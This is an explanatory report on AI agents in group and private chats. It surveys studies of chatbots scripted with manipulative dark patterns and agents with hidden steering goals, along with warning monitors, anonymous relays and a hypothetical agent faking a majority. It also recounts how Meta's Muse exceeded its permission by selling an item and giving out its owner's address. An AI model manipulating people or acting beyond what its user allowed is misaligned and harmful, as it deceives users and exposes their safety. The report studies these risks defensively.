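Participants used a GPT-4o chatbot to plan a week in Paris and research a presentation about social media. In each task, the chatbot used each of the five patterns once, each followed by a choice. In one case it favoured a hotel with lower ratings and a higher price than the alternative.

Thirty people had no help. Two groups of 30 read a briefing on the five patterns beforehand, and one of these groups also had to write a manipulative message. For the last two groups, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked when the classifier detected a pattern, named the suspected category and asked a question to prompt reflection. One of these groups could dismiss the question, but the other had to type a reply before continuing, a forced pause for thought that researchers call "cognitive forcing".

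| Group | Followed the AI's suggestions | Flagged the scripted patterns |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Early briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Early briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Live warning, easy to dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Live warning, reply required | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissible live warning significantly reduced compliance compared with no help. People who got it followed about two fewer of the ten suggestions. Half the people without help chose the worse hotel, compared with 13 per cent of those who got the warning.

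The hotel result is useful because that choice came before the ones at the very end of the tasks, 18 per cent of which people left unanswered. The researchers counted these unanswered choices as resistance, so a group that skipped more of them would look more resistant in the overall compliance figures than it really was.

The two live-warning groups did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't establish that the forced pause made the warning worse. Both briefing groups followed fewer suggestions than people without help. A larger experiment might confirm that difference, so this one doesn't show that briefings fail.

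Poonsiriwong and colleagues had expected the forced pause to work best. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier work in which people relied less on AI if they had to consider why its suggestion might be wrong, although they often found the most effective designs frustrating. Much of the earlier evidence comes from single decisions, whereas AI Watchdog repeatedly interrupted a long conversation. The researchers suggest that writing a reply used up attention people needed to judge the message, but they didn't measure attention. The software also accepted any reply, so a person could type "ok" and move on.

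### Resisting without recognising

Eighty per cent of participants never used the button for flagging a dark pattern. Afterwards, everyone rated how present such patterns had been on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 3.1 among people with the dismissible warning and 3.5 among those with no help, but the difference was not significant. This is odd, because the people with the warning had each seen about 13 alerts.

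The flagging figures are partly a measurement problem, since someone who can already see a barking dog has little reason to click a flag too. But that doesn't explain the ratings. A warning may also change what people look at. Someone who hesitates over a hotel might compare prices and pick the cheaper one without deciding whether the chatbot had manipulated them.

People can also recognise a tactic and still go along with it. Participants flagged anthropomorphisation more than any other pattern, 14 per cent of the time, yet followed 73 per cent of the suggestions that came with it. A person may know that a chatbot can't remember the smell of bread and still want to visit the bakery it recommends. The "Sponsored" labels that Salvi and colleagues tested likewise improved recognition without significantly increasing resistance.

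In Smith and colleagues' experiment, warnings helped people both notice and resist an agent's steering. The 488 participants sought advice from an agent with a harmful hidden goal, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. Half saw a notice after the agent's third reply, followed by small tags under manipulative messages. Clicking a tag highlighted the relevant phrase, explained the tactic and named the motive it might serve. People who saw the warnings rated the advice as more biased and moved 3.3 points towards the agent's position on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 15.3 points for those who didn't.

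These warnings may have increased recognition because they explained the agent's motives, much as a purpose label does before a conversation starts. They were also more accurate than a classifier's guesses. Smith and colleagues tested all the features together, so they can't tell which one protected people.

Even so, people who had been warned showed no resistance in about 40 per cent of their messages, and they challenged the agent's motives in fewer than 5 per cent. In a private conversation, it may be enough for a person to discount the advice silently, but in the supplier chat Hanna's silent doubts would not help Tomas, who would see only that nobody had objected.

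### False alarms

Suppose a group's discussion contains 200 messages, 10 of which steer the group. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the steering messages and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest would give 9 correct warnings and 19 false ones. About two thirds of its warnings would be wrong, even though it classifies 90 per cent of all messages correctly, because ordinary messages far outnumber steering ones.

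AI Watchdog's experiment made this problem look smaller than it would be in normal use, because more than a third of the chatbot's messages were manipulative by design. With the dismissible warning, the classifier caught about 87 per cent of the scripted patterns and flagged about 23 per cent of the ordinary messages. At those rates, the 200-message discussion would produce about 9 correct warnings and 43 false ones. A few of the apparent false alarms may have been manipulative patterns that the chatbot produced unprompted, but human checkers found them in only 2 per cent of the ordinary messages they sampled.

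False alarms can also lead people to reject good advice. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 120 people made decisions, such as whom to hire and where to invest, with help from an AI that was either honest or secretly steering them. For half the people, a second AI, the "warden", read the conversation and sent private advice when it suspected manipulation. The warden reduced the steering AI's success rate from 65.4 to 30.4 per cent. It also reduced the honest AI's success rate by 8.6 percentage points, partly because it mistook a fair discussion of two job candidates for steering.

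The warden's value depends on how common steering is. In 100 conversations, 20 of them with a steering AI, the warden would prevent about 7 bad decisions and about 7 good ones. If steering were rarer, it would prevent more good decisions than bad ones, but it could still do more good than harm, because following bad advice is often worse than missing good advice. For example, when an honest AI asked for access to a folder, people who had been warned were more reluctant to agree, but they typically offered to share specific files instead, so they lost little.

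### Interruption and habituation

Hospitals have used imperfect warnings for much longer. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerts and reports mainly negative effects in 30 of them. Frequent false alarms led some staff to ignore alerts, including ones that could mean a patient was getting worse.

Researchers disagree about why people stop responding to warnings. People may have too many alerts to sort through at once (overload), or they may respond less to a warning as it becomes familiar (habituation). *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) compared these explanations using the records of 112 primary care clinicians. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30 per cent less likely to accept a given reminder. They also accepted fewer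 when more of the reminders were repeats about the same patient. But acceptance of six new reminders did not decline over the months after their introduction, so this study supports overload.

*Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) also found habituation: people heeded warnings about phone apps' permissions much less after three weeks, although the decline was smaller when the warning's appearance kept changing. AI Watchdog's participants used it for less than an hour, so the experiment can't show whether they would still notice the dog after a month.

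The two explanations call for different designs. Changing a warning's appearance might slow habituation, while combining repeated warnings would reduce their number. Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had tried an early version of their interface, and most preferred to continue without repeated interruptions. The final version interrupts once, after which people can choose to open further explanations.

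### Choices for a group version

Designers of a group version would first have to decide whom to warn. If all four colleagues see every warning, the 19 false alarms become 76 interruptions. A public warning could also embarrass Nadia, who built on the agent's question, and it would make dismissing an agent in front of others even more socially difficult.

Private warnings are technically possible. Microsoft's *Send and receive targeted messages in group conversations* describes a preview feature that lets an agent send a group chat message that only one member can see. But if Tomas alone learned that the majority was false, he would have to decide whether to contradict the agent in front of everyone.

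One compromise is to warn one member, who decides whether and how to tell the others. WhatsApp group administrators interviewed for *Creating Group Rules with AI* (2026) similarly wanted to write to rule-breakers themselves, with an AI's help, instead of letting the AI do it. Do, Kong and colleagues (2022), in *How Should the Agent Communicate to the Group?*, found that people who had contributed little felt less embarrassed when an agent's message reached them through a peer. But the chosen member may have a stake in the outcome. Owen, for example, would have little reason to pass on a warning that the agent was pushing Brock.

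The software could collect its warnings and show them once, just before the vote. Staff quoted in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they had opened a patient's chart for another reason, and Nadia might do the same with a warning in the middle of her calculation. Waiting until after the decision is probably worse, since people may stick with their choice, as Salvi and colleagues' shoppers mostly did. However, the software should immediately flag a false claim about what the majority thinks, because people may start giving in to it at once.

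Finally, someone has to decide how suspicious a message must look before it triggers a warning. A stricter threshold might catch only 6 of the 10 steering messages but wrongly flag just 2 per cent of the others, or about 4 messages. *To Err is AI* (Do, Kong and colleagues, 2023) studied a similar choice for an agent that encouraged quiet members of group chats, and concluded that the right balance depends on what the designer wants to achieve. Where false alarms are common, the paper suggests having the agent try to repair its mistakes in the conversation.

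The purchasing department would prefer a threshold that produces few warnings about its own agent, while a colleague who favours Aldane might welcome one that produces many, including false ones. The four could agree on a threshold before the discussion starts, when nobody knows whose side the warnings will help. The four would also need some assurance about the monitor itself. Poonsiriwong and colleagues want independent auditors to check it, because it also influences people and could steer them if its operator had the wrong incentives.

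## An agent that speaks for members who want to stay anonymous

Concealing where an agent's words come from can also protect people. A junior employee who disagrees with a manager may say nothing unless someone else raises the point. *Can You Say This for Me?* (Shen, McMahan and colleagues, 2026) presents SecondVoice, a system in which an agent voices such points in a face-to-face discussion without naming the person who sent them. Fully disclosing the source would expose that person, but if nothing is disclosed, the group can't tell whether a point came from a colleague or from the agent.

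### How SecondVoice works

Everyone in the discussion wears a headset that shows the real room with an animated character, Bob, sitting at the table. A member who wants to raise something opens a menu that only they can see. They choose whether to question, challenge, agree or suggest, pick a topic from the discussion, and select one of three points that a language model has written. They can ask for different options but can't type their own.

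After the member confirms a point, GPT-4o rewrites it to fit the conversation, so the member approves the point but not the final wording. Bob waits for 1.2 seconds of silence, raises a hand and makes the point without mentioning that it came from someone else. If anyone asks a question, Bob can briefly clarify the point, but the member has to return to the menu to add anything more. The software then privately asks the member whether Bob represented them accurately.

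The software also prompts people who have been silent for a while, so it can influence who contributes as well as what they say. One participant used the suggested points to brainstorm. A message can therefore be correctly attributed to a member even if the idea came from the model.

### How listeners treated Bob's points

Shen and colleagues tested SecondVoice with 16 students in four groups of four. In one task, the groups chose a university president, and each member had some private facts about the candidates. In the other, they ranked 15 items by usefulness after a shipwreck. Each group used SecondVoice for one task and an anonymous text board for the other. The researchers had told everyone that Bob's points came from unnamed members.

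Eight people said they had used SecondVoice to express something they did not say aloud, compared with three for the text board, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only five people appear in the logs as senders of the 13 points that Bob delivered, so three of the eight are missing. A technical failure in one session may explain part of this discrepancy.

Related discussion followed four of Bob's 13 points within 20 seconds. When Bob raised a concern about drinking water, four people began working out how much they would need and how to collect it. Nothing similar followed the six posts on the text board, which one participant called "pretty easy to overlook". The two channels differed in many other ways, so the experiment can't show that the voice caused the difference in response.

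Listeners credited Bob with other members' ideas. One recalled what "Bob said" about a candidate's skill with funding, and another participant worried that someone else might take credit for a good idea. Speaking through Bob also did not always protect people's feelings. One participant was uncomfortable when the group stopped treating Bob as a person and dismissed a point the participant had made through him. Another had a better experience and joined in aloud once the group had taken up the point.

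Bob could also make an option seem to have more supporters than it did. One participant said aloud that Candidate C looked ideal and then had Bob agree, so other members could have counted two supporters instead of one. Shen and colleagues warn that one person's view could look shared if that person spoke through Bob repeatedly. They say they did not observe this, but the Candidate C case comes close.

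### When listeners think the point is the machine's

In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tried hiding that a person was involved at all. They formed 24 chat groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior", and told the juniors that their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation. Each group made one decision without AI and one with an agent that regularly posted counterarguments. In half the groups, the junior could also send the agent private messages, which it paraphrased and posted as its own. The seniors knew that the agent was an AI but not that it might be speaking for the junior.

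The researchers mixed the two kinds of message because an ordinary anonymous channel reveals that somebody disagrees. They expected this to make juniors feel safer, but juniors felt less safe.

| Juniors' average rating (out of 7) | No AI | Agent's counterarguments only | Counterarguments mixed with the junior's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
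| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Seniors often dismissed the agent's messages. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one said. This did little harm when the argument was the agent's own, but a junior who had written the point felt the rejection. Only 12 juniors used each version, so the averages are imprecise. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, conclude from the same experiment that protecting someone's anonymity is different from making sure others hear their view as a real person's.

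Lee, Hwang and colleagues suggest that saying a point came from a person, even an unnamed one, might make listeners take it more seriously, but they did not test this. SecondVoice users were told that Bob spoke for real members, and some of Bob's points started discussions. However, the SecondVoice groups had no seniors and heard the points aloud, so comparing the two experiments doesn't show whether disclosing the human source makes a difference.

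Concealment also disadvantages the rest of the group. If the agent in the supplier chat raises a doubt about Aldane, the colleagues need to know whether one of them shares it or whether the agent is following Purchasing's instructions. The European Commission expects an agent to disclose the person it acts for, but doing so here would remove the reason for using the agent. The group might also hear fewer objections, since Jessup, Connolly and Galegher found in *The effects of anonymity on GDSS group process with an idea-generating task* that anonymous members of computer-supported groups made more comments and were more critical and probing.

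### Three candidates in a group of four

Suppose Tomas privately asks the agent to say that Brock's contract is hard to cancel. Hanna knows that she didn't send the point, so if she has no other clues, each of her three colleagues has a one in three chance of being the author. If half the agent's points were its own and members couldn't tell which ones, that chance would fall to one in six. Labeling the point "a member asked me to raise this" would make it more credible, but would raise the chance back to one in three.

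In most groups, there are other clues to who sent a point. The researchers asked 14 SecondVoice participants about guessing senders, and one reported identifying a sender by noticing who was not speaking when Bob delivered the point. The researchers did not test how well people could guess, and colleagues who know one another may do better.

Hayne, Pollard and Rice (2003), in *Identification of Comment Authorship in Anonymous Group Support Systems*, tested whether group members could identify who wrote anonymous comments. They studied 124 business students in established groups of three to five. The groups typed anonymous comments about workplace ethics for 45 minutes. Each person then guessed who had written a sample of the comments, and could leave a comment blank if unsure. On average, 60 per cent of a person's guesses were right, compared with 35 per cent expected by chance. The figure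 was 43 per cent when blanks were counted as errors. Jokes were the easiest comments to attribute, at 68 per cent. The students knew that the researchers would recognise the best guessers in class, so people in an ordinary meeting may try less hard.

Wrong guesses about who proposed an idea can also do harm. Hayne and colleagues point out that a group might reject a good idea because members mistakenly attribute it to a newcomer, or accept a bad one because they think it came from an expert.

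An agent that rewrites a message can remove jokes and favourite phrases, but software may still be able to identify the writer. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, asked Claude Fable 5.2 to identify who wrote anonymous reviews for a machine-learning conference. On a sample of 2,000, it named the right person 55 per cent of the time unaided and 76 per cent when it had a list of 3,672 possible reviewers, whereas Hanna's list has three names. On a separate set of private reviews, having an AI disguise the style reduced two other models' accuracy from about 41 to 15 per cent.

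These figures don't carry over directly to a meeting. The models mostly identified people whose writing they had already seen, and reviews are usually much longer than Bob's two or three sentences. But rewriting a point can't hide what its author had to know to make it. If only Tomas has read Brock's contract, a point about its cancellation terms identifies him however it is worded.

Repeated use makes an anonymous member easier to identify. Suppose each point contains a hint that makes Tomas twice as likely to be the author as either of the other two. After one point, Hanna's estimate of the chance that Tomas is the author is 2/4, or 50 per cent. If she knows that the same person sent three such points, and the hints are independent, her estimate rises to 8/10, or 80 per cent.

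### Disclosing part of the origin

The simplest compromise is to state only that a member asked the agent to raise the point. SecondVoice's users were told this once, before they started. An agent that also makes its own suggestions would need to label each message so that people could tell which ones came from a member. The label still reveals that someone disagrees. If Hanna, Nadia and Owen have all said they support Brock, they can work out that "a member has doubts about Brock" refers to Tomas.

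Another option is to mark which words the agent added. This would have helped when Bob expanded one participant's point into a longer claim, which the participant rated only partially correct. SecondVoice gave that participant no way to correct Bob publicly. But if members write their own messages, marking the agent's additions would also show everyone the author's original phrasing and remove the protection that rewriting gave. In SecondVoice the model wrote the options, so an accurate label would read, "A member chose this point from suggestions written by the AI." Unlike a full contribution trace, this label would tell the group only that a colleague endorses the point.

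Lee, Hwang and colleagues recommend letting senders preview, edit and approve the agent's wording. The agent could then tell the group that a member had approved every word, without showing an earlier draft. But the extra step takes time, and one SecondVoice participant already complained that Bob raised a hand after the group had decided.

Revealing the author later, with consent, would deal with the problem of credit. *Conversational Agents to Facilitate Deliberation on Harmful Content in WhatsApp Groups* (2024) describes an agent that posts a summary of members' opinions without names. All the participants wanted the opinions to be anonymous, but one wanted this to be an optional default. In a small group, one member's choice to be named can make the others easier to identify. If the agent has raised points for two members and Nadia claims one, Hanna has only two candidates left for the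 other. Consent can also be hard to refuse when a manager asks whose idea it was.

For a group like the one in the supplier chat, the best compromise is probably to label each message as either "a member approved this wording" or "the assistant's own suggestion", and to let members claim credit for theirs later. Where revealing any disagreement is dangerous, an agent that raises only its own counterarguments may be safer. Juniors in Lee, Hwang and colleagues' experiment were more satisfied with that version, although the final decisions still followed the seniors' preferences about 80 per cent of the time.

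### Checking that "a member said" is true

A dishonest agent could attach the member label to Purchasing's own arguments. Each of the four colleagues would know they hadn't sent the point but would assume one of the other three had. They could discover the lie by asking everyone, but if the label were true, the same question would put pressure on the member who had sent the point.

Another AI could examine the wording to judge whether the ideas came from a human. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified the ideas as human in 99 per cent of the texts that combined human ideas with AI prose in Desai and colleagues' sample. However, the documents in their collection averaged about 750 words, and a short remark gives a model much less evidence. The test also wouldn't show whether a member sincerely endorsed an idea that the model suggested.

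A cryptographic tool called a ring signature offers a more direct check. *How to Leak a Secret*, by Rivest, Shamir and Tauman, introduced it as a way to prove that one person on a list signed a message without revealing which. The signer uses their own secret key and the other people's public keys, and needs no help from the others. *Privacy on the Blockchain* (2016) contrasts this with group signatures, where a manager holds a master key that can identify any signer. It also notes that hiding the signer gives little privacy in a group of two. In the supplier chat, a ring signature would prove that a colleague had approved the point, but Hanna would still know it was one of three people.

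The signature would have to cover the exact words the agent speaks, since otherwise it would prove only that a member had approved an earlier version. Members would also need to keep their secret keys on devices that the agent's operator doesn't control, or the operator could sign messages in their name.

Some versions of these signatures could help a group credit members for their points and count how many people share an opinion. Park and Sealfon (2019), in *It wasn't me! Repudiability and (Un)claimability of Ring Signatures*, consider signers who later want to claim a message and other people on the list who want to deny it. Claiming would let Tomas prove that a good point was his. Denial is risky in a group of four, because Hanna, Nadia and Owen would identify Tomas if they all proved that they did not sign. *Traceable Ring Signature* describes a scheme that shows everyone when one member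 has submitted the same opinion twice. This would make it harder for one person to pose as several, but linking messages also helps Hanna combine the hints in them. The scheme would not catch someone who speaks openly and then has Bob agree.

The group would also need a log it could trust. SecondVoice's server recorded who used the agent and when, and kept a summary of each person's views. Researchers needed records of use for their analysis, but in a workplace the server might be run by the employer, from whom a member may most want to hide. A log for the group should instead hold the exact words spoken, a signature for each member's point, a label on each point the agent made on its own, and any corrections. It should leave out names, personal profiles and the precise times when members submitted their points.

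Submission times are hard to hide if only one person sends anything. *Accountable Anonymous Group Messaging* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Ford, 2010) describes a protocol that matches each member to exactly one message per round, hides who sent which, and lets the group trace anyone who blocks the system. If every colleague's device sent a message in each round, usually a blank one, the traffic would not reveal who had something to say. Waiting for the next round could make points arrive late, as already happened with Bob.

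Finally, the log should include points that the agent received but never raised. SecondVoice checks whether a waiting point is out of date or repeats something the group has already heard. These checks are sensible, but a biased agent could use them to discard criticism of Brock. Without a record, only the member who submitted the criticism would notice, and complaining would reveal who they were.

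## Agents in messaging apps and workplace chat

In messaging apps, an AI agent can write messages that go out under a person's name, the reverse of SecondVoice, which hid a person behind an AI character. An agent with its own account is fairly easy to label, but that label doesn't cover a personal agent using its owner's account. Tracing what such an agent contributes to a group would take software that reads all the members' messages, and some services encrypt messages so that nobody outside the conversation can read them.

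### How four products handle agents

The table compares ChatGPT's group chats, WhatsApp, Slack and Meta's personal agent Muse. Slack has two rows because people can add an agent to a channel as an app or connect one to their own account.

| Product | Who can add the agent | What it can read | What it keeps | Name on its messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT group chat | Whoever starts the group | The whole conversation | No new memories | ChatGPT |
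| WhatsApp, agents from other companies (test version) | One user, in a one-to-one chat | Only that chat | Depends on the developer, who can access the messages | A name the user chose |
| Slack, as an app | A member, if administrators allow it | Messages to the app, and any conversation it joins | Depends on the app | The app's name |
| Slack, connected to an account | The account's owner | Channel and thread histories | Depends on the agent | The owner's name or a shared bot's |
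| Muse on Facebook Marketplace | The account's owner | Chats with buyers | What it learns about the owner, who can tell it to forget | The owner's name |

ChatGPT's group chats were the closest of these to the supplier chat. According to OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025), the agent followed the whole conversation and decided when to reply. OpenAI suggested using it as an "impartial referee" in friendly debates. The agent did not use anyone's personal ChatGPT memory. If someone turned a private chat into a group, OpenAI copied the earlier conversation into the group, so Tomas's colleagues would have seen what he had already asked.

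Two features could still have tilted a discussion. Users could give ChatGPT custom instructions for each group, and the other members would need to see these to know what it had been told to do. Which model wrote each reply depended partly on the subscription of the person it was answering. If Hanna paid for ChatGPT and Tomas didn't, Hanna might have got better-argued replies under the same "ChatGPT" name. OpenAI called group chats a pilot and stopped people from creating new ones on 9 July 2026, according to its *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*.

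WhatsApp has so far kept other companies' agents out of groups. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out chats with third-party agents* (2026) describes a test in which each user can connect up to five agents, each in its own chat. An agent can't follow a group discussion by itself, but Tomas could paste the group's messages into his private chat with it, and the other three members would see no sign of this. He would also be giving the agent's developer access to what his colleagues wrote.

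In Slack, one member can give an agent access to what everyone in a conversation writes. According to Slack's help pages, an AI app starts with access only to the messages people send it and gains access to a channel when someone adds it there. Administrators can require approval before anyone installs an app. According to Slack, members can choose which agents appear at the top of their own screen, but this doesn't stop an agent from reading what they write.

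Members may also not know which of their messages the agent used. An app can fetch a thread's earlier messages and choose which ones to pass to its language model, according to Slack's *Developing an agent*. Slack shows an indicator while the agent is working, with a stop button if the developer has built support for it. The indicator would look the same whether the agent used everyone's messages for its summary or only Owen's and Nadia's. According to Slack, people can also set agents to work on a schedule, so a useful label on a scheduled post would name whoever set up the task.

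The same agent may also give colleagues different answers. Slack's Agentforce agents draw only on information the person asking has permission to see, and Slack advises people to take care when sharing the answers with their team. The restriction protects confidential files, but Hanna and Owen could ask the same question about Brock, get different answers and have no way to check each other's sources. If Owen shared his prompt, Hanna would get an answer based on her own permissions rather than the one that persuaded him.

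### Agents that post as their owners

In *AI Gone Rogue*, Saeed (2026) describes an odd message from a colleague that turned out to have come from an AI. Saeed, a software developer at Microsoft, points out that readers naturally assume a colleague wrote, checked and stands behind any message sent under their name. He therefore told his own agent, GitHub Copilot, to explain that its messages to colleagues were automated and to add a picture of HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The caption on one reply reads, "This reply was posted automatically by Rehan's AI agent (GitHub Copilot)."

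That caption discloses that an AI wrote the message and whom the AI works for, which is roughly what the European Commission expects of agents under Article 50. But Saeed admits that an agent can fail to follow such an instruction. The caption also depends on each owner wanting a label, and some owners would rather their agent sounded like them.

In September 2026, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, gave Muse control of his Facebook Marketplace listing for a used keyboard. He told it to keep its messages to buyers "short, casual, and human", according to Chatbots Behaving Badly, a site run by the commentator Markus Brinsa. When Muse asked for permission to run the listing, Robb chose "Allow Always" over "Allow One Time".

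Muse accepted an offer of CA$10 for the CA$15 keyboard and gave the buyer, Usman, Robb's home address. When Usman arrived with his wife and daughter, the reply from Robb's account was "Yep, I'm here!" Robb wasn't at home and didn't know about the sale. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) quotes Robb's later description of Muse as "almost like teasing the guy". Usman told the Guardian that he thought he was talking to Robb throughout, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026). He learned otherwise a day later, from the first message that Robb wrote himself.

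Meta responded that Muse usually asks for permission, according to *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026). Robb had given permission once, for more than he realised. He thought "Allow Always" covered replies to messages, and expected Muse to check with him before accepting an offer. When he asked why it had given out his address, Muse answered that it had treated the pickup location and his approval of automatic replies as permission. An AI's explanation of its own behaviour may not be accurate, but after telling Muse to stop, Robb tested it with friends and found that it sent the address again.

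This was a sale between two people, but the same thing could happen in a group. Suppose Tomas is in another meeting and has a personal agent handling his work chat. The agent reads the false summary and replies, under his name, that Brock is fine. Hanna then gives in because three colleagues appear to agree, although Tomas hasn't read the discussion. Labeling the reply as the agent's would help, but the group might still count it as Tomas's vote. It would be safer to let the agent pass on information but require Tomas to confirm each message that commits him to a decision, because a standing permission like Robb's would defeat the purpose.

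Whether a messaging service can add the label itself depends on how the agent gets into the chat.

- **Through an official connection.** Slack lets outside AI systems read complete channel histories and send, schedule or draft messages through a server built on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI systems to other software. Redpanda's *Slack Managed MCP Server*, another such connection, lets an agent post either through a shared bot or under each user's own identity. The service can tell that these messages came through a connected program, so it could attach a label that the owner can't remove.
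- **Through a browser.** Muse has its own web browser, according to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp*. When an agent clicks and types in a website where its owner is logged in, the site may see only the owner's account. It would have to guess from behaviour, as Reddit does with unregistered bots. Meta runs both Muse and Marketplace, so it was in a better position than most companies to tell Usman that software was writing.
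- **By hand.** If Owen copies an agent's argument into the chat, the service has no reliable way to know.

The label's wording also matters, because "AI-written" could cover anything from a corrected spelling to a message its supposed author has never seen. Colleagues probably care more about whether a person approved the message, so labels such as "posted automatically" and "drafted by AI, approved by Owen" would be more useful. Owen could still approve a draft without reading it, but unlike Robb, he would have knowingly put his name to it.

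### The privacy cost of tracing influence

An agent's influence shows up in what other people write, such as Nadia's delivery requirement, so a contribution trace has to cover their messages as well as the agent's. This means the software has to read messages from people who may never have agreed to have them analyzed, including people who don't use AI.

Krištopaitytė (2026) warns in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* that the memory of Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, may hold information about its users' friends, family and contacts. Asking an agent to forget something may come too late. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Sataua that there is "no taking back" data an agent has already seen.

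In an end-to-end encrypted chat, only the devices in the conversation hold the keys needed to read the messages. The messaging company can't run a contribution trace or a steering detector on its own servers, even if every member wants one. Someone in the group would have to let software read the messages on their device or send them to an outside service.

A more private server solves only part of this problem. Meta plans a version of Muse that runs on a cloud computer encrypted with a key only the user holds, so Meta can't see the data (*Introducing Muse*, 2026). If Owen used it in the supplier chat, Meta couldn't read Hanna's messages, but Owen's agent still could.

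Designers can collect less data, but each way of doing so hides some of the agent's influence.

| Design | What it could detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis on a member's device | The false majority, and the link between the agent's question and Nadia's calculation | Private channels on other people's devices, and patterns across many groups |
| Reading only messages addressed to the agent | What members asked the agent and how it replied | Whether anyone used the reply, and whether a claim about the group was true |
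| Storing counts but no text | That the agent sent 3 of 40 messages, and when | Everything the messages said |

On-device analysis loses the least information, because the software can read whatever the device's owner can. A later version of AI Watchdog could work this way. A model small enough for a phone would probably make more mistakes, though, and auditors couldn't estimate an agent's average effect unless many devices shared their results. Consent also remains a problem, because Hanna might not want Owen's phone to analyse everything she writes, even if the text never leaves it.

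If the software reads only messages addressed to the agent, it protects people who want to avoid AI. It also limits what the agent can do, since an agent that hasn't read the discussion can't easily summarise it wrongly. But a member can describe the discussion to the agent inaccurately, or post the agent's answer as their own idea. Nadia's calculation was the most important effect of the agent's question, but the software would never read it because she addressed it to her colleagues.

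Counts are the easiest to collect, and a service can often count encrypted messages without reading them, but counts would not show whether the agent had changed the outcome. DiMicco's test with displays of recorded debates showed that they are not completely private either.

### Signal's block on screen-reading assistants

On 20 November 2026 Signal, an encrypted messaging app, announced that it was restricting the ability of AI assistants built into phones to capture its users' chats. Apple's Siri AI and Google's Gemini can read what is on a phone's screen to answer questions and carry out tasks. The phone has already decrypted any message it displays, so the assistant doesn't need to break the encryption. Signal's president, Whittaker (2026), argues in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy* that the captured text can go to a database on the phone or to a remote server, which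 puts everyone in the conversation at risk.

On iOS 27, the latest iPhone operating system, Signal has a setting called "Block Siri AI" that prevents all screenshots inside the app. The setting is on by default, according to *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents* (Klosowski, 2026). When Pogorelec took a test screenshot, it showed only Signal's logo on a white background (*Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages*, 2026).

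The Android version turns on a similar setting, called "Screen security", only when it detects an assistant trying to read the screen. Signal didn't block screenshots from the start because the app can't reliably detect screenshot attempts on many manufacturers' phones, so screenshots would fail without explanation and confuse people. A prompt lets the user turn the protection off, and won't reappear for 90 days, according to *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026).

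Whittaker calls the remedy incomplete. An agent could still find messages in files stored on the device. Signal has no equivalent block on Mac computers, where it advises people to exclude the app in Siri's settings. Other companies' agents, including Muse, can use accessibility permissions, which are meant to help people with disabilities use their devices but can also give a program access to other apps. Keverenge (2026) notes in *Signal is blocking screenshots* that the Android block also fails on phones where Signal can't detect the assistant. Members can also copy messages into an AI by hand.

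The biggest weakness of Signal's block for a group is that one unprotected device exposes everyone's messages. Suppose each member's device has a 90 per cent chance of blocking assistants, independently of the others. The chance that every device blocks them is about 66 per cent in a group of four, but only 12 per cent in a group of 20. A purpose label, by contrast, can work if just one member reads it and speaks up.

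The block may still reduce covert influence. If Tomas's assistant can't read the supplier chat, it can't advise him on the discussion unless he describes or copies it, which takes effort and makes him aware that he is asking for help. But the block doesn't show the other members whether he asked for help or which of his arguments came from the assistant.

A ban on screenshots would also block protective tools, since a program that read members' screens to warn them about steering would need the same access as Siri AI. When Signal introduced a similar block on Windows in 2025 to keep Microsoft's Recall feature from storing pictures of chats, it acknowledged that screen readers and magnifiers for people with visual impairments might not work properly unless users turned the block off.

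Whittaker wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to give developers a documented way to keep AI out of an app without damaging the app's other functions. Such controls might let an app block a general assistant while allowing a screen reader, or a monitor that the whole group had accepted. The app could also warn the group that an assistant might be able to read the chat from one member's device. In a group of four, however, the others might soon work out whose device it was, and that person might have turned the protection off only because they needed a screen reader.
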